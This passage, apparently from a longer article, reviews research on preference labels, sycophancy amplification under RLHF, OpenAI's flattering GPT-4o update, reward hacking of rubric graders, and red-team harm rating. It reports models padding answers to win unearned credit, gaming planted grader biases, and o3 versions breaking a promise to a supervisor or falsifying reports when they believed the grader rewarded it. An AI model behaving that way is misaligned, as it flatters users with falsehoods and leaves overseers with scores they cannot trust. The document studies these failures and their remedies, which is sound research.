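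Wu had 50 crowdworkers each compare 20 pairs of AI answers from the preference data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. After half of the choices, Wu showed the crowdworker the chosen answer alone on a new page and asked them to explain the choice. Four times per person, Wu instead showed the rejected answer, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." AI models sorted the 200 explanations given for these swapped answers, with manual checks.

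| What the explanation showed | Number out of 200 |
|---|---|
| The rater noticed the swap | 18 |
| The reasons fit the answer on the page, which the rater had rejected | 42 |
| The reasons fit the answer the rater had originally chosen | 69 |
| The reasons were too vague to fit either answer in particular | 71 |

Raters failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none of their four. One pair of answers explained why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A rater chose the answer that mentioned the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The rater praised it as specific and accurate.

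Some raters may have suspected the swapping without saying so. In a questionnaire afterward, nine people who had reported none of their own swaps described it. The page also hid the second answer. Many professional rating tools keep both answers on the screen, which would probably make a swap easier to spot.

The study suggests that many of the raters' preferences were weak. Their original choices matched those of Anthropic's crowdworkers only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance. The study does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the raters had made their choices before the swap.

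### Bad labels that accuracy does not reveal

Wu then tested how unreliable labels affect reward models by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of 160,800 training pairs from the same Anthropic data. The smaller of two reward models became only 0.9 percentage points less accurate at predicting human choices in new pairs when 10% of the labels were swapped, and 4.5 points less accurate when 30% were swapped.

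The gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved in the smaller model, which had 86 million parameters, when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and in a model with 2 billion parameters when about 33% were wrong. Wu treats this gap as the strength of the training signal.

A smaller gap is partly the expected result of fitting a Bradley-Terry model to noisier labels. Suppose raters prefer one answer 90% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. If 16% of the labels are swapped at random, that answer wins only 77% of the time in the data, and the gap falls to 1.2, though the better answer still has the higher score.

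With 30% of the labels swapped, the smaller reward model changed its pick in about 20% of the test pairs, far more than the small loss of accuracy would suggest. The correlation between its scores and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29. With half the labels swapped, the labels carried no information about quality, but the rank correlation between score and length was still 0.39. A reward model can therefore come to favor long answers even when the labels do not favor them.

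Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and measured the quality of the picks by the undamaged model's scores. The more labels Wu had swapped, the less the selection improved the answers, and with half of them swapped it did no better than picking at random. Yet every damaged model's own scores went up as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the selection was working.

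### What this means for asking raters why

Reasons like those in Wu's study could mislead anyone who tried to derive criteria from them. In 42 cases, the rater gave reasons for an answer they had not chosen. In ordinary rating, where nobody swaps the answers, such an explanation looks the same as a sincere one because both fit the chosen answer. Wu also cites an experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but none mentioned its position.

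Still, 69 explanations fit the answer that the rater had chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. These raters seem to have remembered something about their choice. So reasons can be worth collecting, but a developer should test them before building a rubric on them. The developer could start by checking each reason against both answers. "Gives clear steps" can't explain a preference if the rejected answer gives the same steps. Raters could also name what they will look for before they choose, as Wu recommends, which is a step toward a rubric.

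Research on model graders suggests that even imperfect reasons contain useful information. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) found that graders trained to match both human verdicts and human-written reasons did better than graders trained on verdicts alone. Graders trained only on the reasons gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning. *Judging the Justification* (2026) took explanations that had all led to the correct verdict and ranked them by quality. Training a grader on these rankings raised its accuracy by 6.2 percentage points on one benchmark and 3.5 on another.

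Model graders do not necessarily know their own choices better than people do. Wu calmly and falsely told 15 of them that they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always objected, while the other six accepted the false statement in 4 to 33% of cases. Some graders were apparently relying on their earlier explanations, which they could reread. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when the conversation contained only its choice, without the explanation. In another test, Wu stated the choice correctly but argued that the other answer was much better, and the median grader gave in 91.4% of the time.

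### How a small bias toward agreement grows

Giving in like this is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. If a user writes, "I take ibuprofen two hours after my blood-pressure tablets, so they can't affect each other," a sycophantic answer agrees. If raters slightly prefer such answers, RLHF can turn that preference into a strong habit in the model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when this happens.

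In the simplest case, all answers that agree with the user's false claim get one score and all answers that correct it get another. If training reaches its mathematical optimum, then

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × exp(s × gap)

where the gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and s is how strongly training pursues the score. If the gap is positive, agreement becomes more common, and it keeps growing as s increases.

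Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with the false claim 62% of the time, a gap of about 0.5 under the Bradley-Terry model, and the untrained model agrees with the claim in 20% of its answers. Training raises that share to 29% when s is 1, 65% when s is 4, and 93% when s is 8, even though the raters' preference was mild.

Because real answers get many different scores, training increases agreement with a false claim if the average of exp(s × score) is higher for answers that agree with the claim than for answers that correct it. Under gentle training (small s), this depends on which group has the higher average score. Under strong training (large s), a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. Training has little effect if the original model almost never agrees with the claim, because there are few agreeing answers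 to favor.

The strength of raters' preferences also matters. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth because it is obviously dangerous. Agreeing answers win most comparisons, but their average score is slightly lower than that of the alternatives because the Bradley-Terry model gives so much weight to the near-unanimous rejection. Reliable rejection of the worst cases can therefore outweigh a mild general preference for agreement.

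Shapira and colleagues checked how common the condition is in publicly available reward models. They took many questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer and had a model write 128 answers to each, 64 that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. For 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

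They propose subtracting a fixed penalty from the score whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. In the simplest case above, the right penalty equals the gap. The penalty in effect adds one explicit criterion to a holistic score, and it works only if something can reliably detect such agreement.

### How biased are the ratings?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a bias toward agreement in three large sets of human choices. They used a model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's grades matched the majority of three human judges in 92% of 299 test cases.

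| Source of the human choices | Preferred answer agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Arena's visitors | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points |
| Community Alignment, with raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points |

The bias is small, and much of it is harmless because a good answer should agree with a user who is right. It is more worrying when the user is wrong. For invalid moral or personal claims, the gap was +23.4 points among Arena's visitors, +3.4 among Anthropic's crowdworkers, and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

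Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may hold the mistaken belief that the question contains. That fits Arena, where visitors rate answers to their own questions, but Anthropic's crowdworkers also chose their own requests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the instructions and the choice of raters matter too. Under either explanation, a developer could reduce the bias and still collect overall verdicts, for instance by having someone other than the user rate the answer.

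Human ratings don't explain all sycophancy either. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three openly documented model families through training. On three tests of sycophancy, the models' scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest late increase on a test of agreement with users' opinions came from a different training stage, which rewards answers that a computer can check.

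These models were small, and some of their earlier training data came from larger models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences may have influenced the small models indirectly. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different kinds of sycophancy start at different points in training. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted toward a wrong answer when the question included somebody's claim that it was right. When a user merely objected to an answer they had given, they mostly kept it, but later training made them more likely to abandon it. The theory of amplification is compatible with both papers because it describes when existing sycophancy grows, not where it begins.

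### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

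OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, 2025, added that the update had included a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-based reward contributed.

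A thumbs-up is the simplest form of holistic judgment. It records that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer was correct or merely pleasant. Users who click it are also rating replies to their own messages, which Shapira and colleagues suspect is the situation that produces the most bias.

Holistic judgment also provided the only warning. Before each release, experienced OpenAI staff talk to the new model to see how it behaves, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this version felt slightly off. But OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and so did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. OpenAI released it because those users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who commented on the post, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers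 over the testers.

The favorable A/B tests were weaker evidence than they looked because they measured users' approval, which the update had trained the model partly to win. A model that had learned to flatter would likely do well on such a test, much as a flawed reward model's score keeps rising after quality starts to fall. The testers' opinions were more independent because the new training reward did not include them.

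However, none of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's written principles for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, but no test before release measured it. A specific criterion, such as "corrects the user's false claims", might have produced a result that was harder to dismiss than the testers' vague unease.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the A/B tests looked good.

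## What a model learns from a written rubric

If OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on a written criterion such as "corrects the user's false claims", anyone could have read what that part of the training rewarded. People can't read this from unexplained preferences. Training on rubrics has also improved models' results on several benchmarks. But a model trained on a rubric still learns whatever raises its score, and a bad answer can score well if the grader credits a criterion it does not meet, or if it meets the criteria but has a fault that the rubric leaves out.

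Mahmoud and colleagues measured both problems. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak model grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which played no part in the training, then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

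### Points for criteria the answer does not meet

With the weak grader, the training score kept rising after real progress had stopped. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 over the first 250 training steps, then fell to 0.36 by step 450.

To see what the model was learning, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at new credits every 25 steps. A new credit is a criterion that the training grader marks as met now but did not mark as met 25 steps earlier. They counted it as wrong if all three panel models rejected it, and calculated

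share of wrong new credits = weight of wrong new credits / weight of all new credits

Suppose the grader newly credits the three positive criteria in the ibuprofen rubric, which are worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and the whole panel rejects only the 2-point criterion about the kidneys. The rejected share of the newly credited points is then 2/10, or 20%. The actual figures cover 300 test prompts in each subject.

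| Subject | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

The 65% rate in medicine covers only the credits the model gained through training, not all its points, and doubtful cases are probably overrepresented among those new credits. In the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of medical criteria. But the 65% rate misses some errors, because it counts a credit as wrong only when the panel is unanimous.

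Scores on HealthBench, which uses physician-written rubrics, showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak grader improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 but fell back to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader reached 0.316. The problem persisted when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The share of wrong new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

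They collected 53,447 cases from the four main runs in which the grader had wrongly given credit, and had GPT-5.4 describe why the grader had made each error. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented.

| What the grader did | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted part of a criterion as the whole | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the drug interaction and the reason for it, but the answer gives no reason |
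| Treated something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a statement that ibuprofen can weaken the tablets' effect, but the answer only advises checking blood pressure more often |
| Accepted something related but different | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the risk to the kidneys, but the answer mentions the risk to the stomach |

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both. The graders already had instructions to mark a criterion as met only if the answer met every part of it. Splitting a compound criterion into separate items might prevent the first kind of error, though Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

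### Higher scores, worse answers

Even after Mahmoud and colleagues trained their medical model with the strong grader, the panel usually preferred its answers to the untrained model's only when judging with the rubrics. Across 500 prompts, the three graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without them.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
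|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The graders scored the five separate qualities before giving an overall score, so their judgments were not purely holistic. Padding directly lowers the scores for two of those qualities, conciseness and relevance. The graders also had instructions to score an answer that listed many items but got several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. In effect, the panel was using a short general rubric that penalized the kind of answer the training had encouraged. With different instructions, the panel's preference for the untrained model might have been weaker.

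The choice of rubric also affected the size of the conflict. The panel sometimes favored the trained model when judging with the rubric but the untrained one when judging without it. Among pairs with a clear winner both ways, this happened in 70% with the training collection's rubrics and 33% with HealthBench's rubrics and prompts. Mahmoud and colleagues used HealthBench only for testing, so the result does not show how a model would turn out if a developer trained it on physicians' rubrics.

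### Why rubrics reward saying more

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for what it includes. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or clear formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that reward avoiding something undesirable or require the grader to check that the answer is correct carried 8.6%. Criteria for specific statements alone carried 49.4% of the weight, and those for verified correctness carried 3.6%.

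A rubric writer can list what a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer might mislead, ramble or get a fact wrong. The ibuprofen rubric gives 4 of its 14 points for avoiding bad advice, a better balance than most rubrics in the collection, but it still misses the false claim about spacing the doses.

Under such a rubric, an extra claim rarely lowers the score. If it matches a criterion, the score rises, and if it is false but no criterion covers it, the score stays the same. Adding the yes-or-no criterion "contains no false claims" would help, but an answer can lose those points only once, so further false claims would not lower its score.

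The trained model's results fit this explanation. It met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its result on the absence and correctness criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

As training went on, answers that met more presence criteria than earlier answers to the same prompt also tended to make more claims (correlation 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). But meeting more criteria had practically no correlation with the share of claims that were false (−0.01). The model may therefore have made more claims with about the same accuracy per claim. That is still a problem for readers. If 5% of claims are false and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is 40% in an answer with 10 claims and 76% in one with 28.

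This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics to see whether the decline would disappear, and they had the resources for only one run of each setup. The judges were also all models. The panel agreed with medical and science experts on single criteria about as well as experts usually agree with each other, but this check did not cover which answers people would prefer overall. Human readers might mind the extra length less than the panel did, given how often the lawyers in the earlier study chose the longer document.

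Later papers look for a different cause or try to correct the balance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) starts from the same reversal but examines the weighted total, which Sadler had also criticized. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes two more direct changes. The first adds two general criteria to every rubric, requiring each part of the answer to be necessary and each claim to be correct. The second has a model give more weight to existing criteria about what to avoid. Both changes still need a grader that can recognize a false claim.

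### How soon a model finds a grader's weakness

In an ordinary training run, it is hard to tell when a model starts exploiting its grader, because nobody knows all the grader's biases. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this difficulty by planting a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates

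training score = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen irrelevant feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid format. Since the researchers record the rubric score separately, they can see when the model starts to earn the bonus at the expense of the task.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and one for health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

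| Rewarded feature | Instructions: hacking began at step | Health: hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Not seen | 68 |
| Rigid format | 301 | Not seen |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

The model exploited a feature sooner if good answers tended to contain it early in training. Wang and colleagues measured this with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 on instructions and 0.57 on health questions, and the model took more than 450 steps to exploit it. For particular words, the ratios were 1.09 and 0.91. A feature that often accompanies good work gets reinforced along with it. If the same holds for natural biases, a grader's preference for long answers could be one of the first a model exploits, because longer answers are often more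 complete early in training.

Learning to exploit the planted bias, a bonus for self-praise, made the model worse on HealthBench. It scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after ordinary rubric training, but only 36.1 after training with the bonus.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that reads training logs to find the step where hacking began, without access to the separate scores. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Simpler monitors that judged each step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six runs, since a habit such as self-praise is easier to spot by comparing early answers with late ones. Real graders have several biases at once, which would make the task harder. The agent also only detects hacking and does not correct it.

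### Better graders and earlier stopping

A stronger grader is the most obvious remedy, and it clearly reduces wrong credits. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it also reduced the loss in overall quality when answers were judged without the rubric. In medicine, quality fell by 2.26 points on the seven-point scale after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. But even the best of the four trained models won only 37.6% of comparisons with its untrained version. A strong grader also costs more, and it has to mark every answer at every training step.

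Developers can instead stop training before quality falls, if they can tell when that is. The training score is no help, because it kept rising to the end or nearly to the end in all four runs. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside grader. They let the model see the rubric and write ten answers to each prompt, then measure how likely the model would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric:

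gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to answer as though it had been given the rubric. In every run, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

In the same experiment, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the panel when it was shown the rubric. That is about twice the best score that training with the weak grader achieved when the model couldn't see the rubric. Much of what the model lacked was therefore knowledge of the rubric's requirements. Some of this knowledge was medical, since many criteria state the required fact, but some was only about which topics and disclaimers to include.

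This remedy limits how far a model can exploit a rubric but does not improve the rubric. Changing the rubric during training could improve it. Rezaei and colleagues add criteria by comparing pairs of new answers. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises existing criteria in response to the model's errors and changes the weights of groups of criteria, while trying to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require. Such methods can respond to unforeseen tricks, but only after the model has started using them, and only if whoever revises the rubric recognizes them as tricks.

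### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) change which criteria count without rewriting any of them. At each training step, they remove a random share of every rubric, keeping at least three criteria, and score all 16 answers to a prompt on those that remain. A habit that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a bulleted summary, then earns points only at steps where that criterion is kept.

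Leaving out criteria at random makes the reward for that habit less steady, but its average relative to other answers stays the same, apart from a scaling factor that the training method removes. Suppose two answers each lead the rest by 10 points, one through a single 10-point criterion and the other through ten 1-point criteria. If each criterion has an independent 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 5 points, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the first answer and about 1.6 for the second. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow tricks more than that of broad improvements, though they present this as an intuition and not an established mechanism.

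They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, then scored the trained models on separate benchmarks. The table shows its scores for the largest model.

| Criteria left out at each step | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average late in training | Science: best score | Science: average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
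| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Omitting criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score fell by 21.5 points from its peak when no criteria were omitted and by 16.4 when half were. Stopping at the peak would have given a much better science model than omitting criteria and continuing to train. Omission is therefore most useful when a developer can't tell where the peak is. It also needs no extra grading.

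Leaving out too many criteria can lower scores. When 60% were omitted, the medical score late in training was half a point lower than with no omission, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the current answers, also did worse than using the unchanged rubric. Yang, Guo and colleagues suspect that it increased the pressure on the very criteria the model was learning to game.

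Overlapping criteria make random omission less effective, because a near-copy of an omitted criterion may still reward the same trick. If three criteria reward much the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%. Group dropping also raised the stronger grader's scores in both subjects and at every model size. The overlap Sadler complained about therefore matters for training even where it makes little difference to a grade.

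Random omission can't add a criterion that the rubric's author forgot. The stronger grader in these tests also worked from rubrics, so its scores mainly show that the model received less undeserved credit. They do not show that a reader without a rubric would have preferred the answers.

### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor looks for missing criteria before training begins. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, start with a rubric written by an AI model and repeat a cycle of attack and repair, for at most seven rounds:

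1. An attacking model writes an answer that should get full marks despite a serious fault.
2. A grader checks that the answer really does get full marks, and another model checks that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repairing model revises the rubric so that it catches the fault.
4. The grader confirms that the bad answer now loses points, and a reviewing model checks that the useful criteria are still there.

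In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, and the repaired one also catches the false location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested RubricArmor's rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. The rubrics ranked the pairs correctly 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model had written in a single attempt. The rubrics hardly grew, going from an average of 4.4 criteria to 4.7 on one benchmark. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacking model described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer.

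Training with the rubrics also gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models. RubricArmor led in every comparison that adjusted for length or style, so longer answers do not explain its whole advantage. But model graders judged the results, and the experiment did not directly measure how often the trained models exploited their rubrics.

RubricArmor can find only faults that its models can detect. In the ibuprofen case, the attacking model might well write an answer that includes the false claim about spacing the doses. If the checking model judged the claim to be true, the rubric would not change. A pharmacist could check the answers instead, at least for the most dangerous topics.

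*ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) suggests that AI-written rubrics often need such repairs. It provides 169 impossible tasks, each with a record of which claims an answer may and may not make, and tests whether dishonest answers can exploit the rubrics. On 45 tasks chosen as especially hard, dishonest answers exploited even the best rubric-writing model's rubrics 36% of the time. They never exploited rubrics that followed the record. These rates depend on how researchers check for exploitation. With one model's rubrics, answers and scores held fixed, three versions of the check gave rates of 33%, 76% and 67%.

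### Models that reason about the grader

In the cases so far, a model could have learned to exploit a rubric by trial and error, without knowing that a grader existed. But some models reason about their graders. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026). The paper defines reward-seeking as acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, because a model can hack rewards without thinking about a grader, for example by habitually skipping difficult tests, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behavior.

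The researchers examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed to increase its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the company's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool they needed for a programming task.

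| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken the promise at about the higher rate before it saw any of the documents. It became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and the leadership's opposite preference had little effect. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. As training went on, the model also sided with the grader more on harmless matters of programming style, while its choices between users, leadership and the law changed comparatively little.

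Reward hacking may strengthen the tendency. Another organization had trained a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on programming tests. On one question of style, the grader's supposed preference shifted the original model's behavior by 33 percentage points and the cheating model's by 86.

These results come from a single o3 training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The models had learned from graders that check code, so the study does not show how often a model reasons this way about a rubric for medical advice. It also can't show how o3 behaved after safety training.

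The implication for rubrics is still worrying, especially for criteria that recur across many prompts and are easy to guess. If a model tells patients to ask a pharmacist only because it predicts that a grader will reward the advice, it may stop when it predicts no grading. Its rubric score would not show this, because a model that gave the advice to help the patient would earn the same points. Keeping the rubric secret offers limited protection, since Mahmoud and colleagues' model was never shown its rubrics during training but still learned from the scores alone to add far more safety disclaimers.

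Holistic judgment doesn't remove the problem, since a model can also learn to predict what raters like. But a written rubric lets a developer withhold some criteria from training and test whether the model meets them anyway. If scores on the withheld criteria fell while the training score rose, that would be a warning sign. Good scores on them would be less conclusive, because a capable model may guess what they are.

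Even a direct test can fail for this reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that a late version of o3 answered 4 when asked for a random odd number alongside a stray note about a grader that rewards even numbers. But in other trials, which openly stated the grader's preference, Højmark and colleagues found a model that suspected a test and sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that choice.

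## Rating harm in red-teaming

A model may behave well only when there are signs that a grader will reward it, so developers also try to provoke harmful answers and have someone judge the results. Judging harm is different from judging quality because two people with different values can agree on every fact about an answer and still disagree about whether it is harmful. Severely harmful answers are also rare, and missing one usually does more damage than flagging a harmless one.

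Suppose one answer in 1,000 is severely harmful, and a rater flags 90% of the harmful answers and 2% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 answers, the rater would catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag 1,998 harmless ones, so only about 4% of the flags would be correct. A rater who marked every answer harmless would be right 99.9% of the time but would miss all 100 harmful answers.

A majority vote treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, a developer should flag an answer whenever the probability that it is harmful is above

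1 / (1 + k)

If missing a harmful answer is nine times as bad as flagging a harmless one, an answer is worth flagging once the chance that it is harmful reaches 10%, and many of the flagged answers will turn out to be harmless.

### Leaving "harmful" undefined

For Anthropic's 2022 study *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 US crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get harmful output from AI assistants. The researchers chose not to define "harmful", which they considered complex and subjective. After each conversation, the crowdworker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

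Three reviewers then rated each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted only whether each rating was at least 3, so part of the disagreement was about how successful an attack had been. It reached 0.55 when they also excluded the attacker's rating.

These figures do not show what caused the remaining disagreement. Values probably played a part, but lack of knowledge may have too. Ganguli and colleagues were not sure that crowdworkers knew enough about weapons or chemistry to judge instructions for making a bomb or methamphetamine.

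### The verdict depends on who is on the panel

Three or four raters per conversation are too few to show whether groups of people judge harm differently. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) therefore had 123 people in the US rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. They recruited raters of different ages, genders and ethnic groups, and later removed 19 for poor work, leaving 104.

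The raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of safety policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any of them, the researchers counted that rater's verdict as "unsafe". This rule makes misses less likely but false alarms more likely. A rater with an independent 3% chance of wrongly answering "yes" to each question would call 39% of safe conversations unsafe. In practice, 33% of all verdicts were "unsafe", just over 60% were "safe", and the rest were "unsure".

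Even with the same list of questions, the raters agreed poorly. In *GRASP*, Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023) report a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.145 and 0.215 within each ethnic group. They suggest that alpha may overcorrect for the larger number of "safe" verdicts, and other measures showed much higher agreement. Gender and age made no significant difference on their own, but combinations of gender and ethnicity did. Alpha was 0.073 among Asian women and 0.218 among White men. Agreement was higher among the White men largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe", which doesn't make them better judges of harm.

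Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, describe one conversation that divided the raters. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replies that it will be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the history of racist violence against Black Americans explains the difference.

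Most developers use only a few raters per conversation, so their choice of raters could decide a case like this. If those percentages held more widely, a panel of three Black raters would have a 78% chance of a majority for "unsafe", and a panel of three White raters a 30% chance. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, so the gap is probably smaller in most conversations.

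Safety experts at Google also judged each conversation. They disagreed with the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30%, only the experts considered the conversation unsafe, and in 4%, only the crowd did. If the experts were right, majority voting mostly erred by missing unsafe conversations, which is the more serious error. But these experts also write the guidelines for raters, so their judgments may partly reflect company policy, which covers matters such as promoting brands as well as serious harm.

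### Specific rules and a third opinion

In Google DeepMind's *STAR*, by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), each conversation tested one written rule, as with Sparrow. Medical professionals judged whether the chatbot had broken the medical rules, and fact-checkers did the same for the rules on public discourse. When an attack targeted a demographic group, members of that group usually judged whether the chatbot had produced hate speech or stereotypes.

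Two raters read each of the study's 8,360 conversations, chose one of four ratings from "definitely broken" to "definitely not broken", and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave another rating with reasons. The researchers kept all three ratings.

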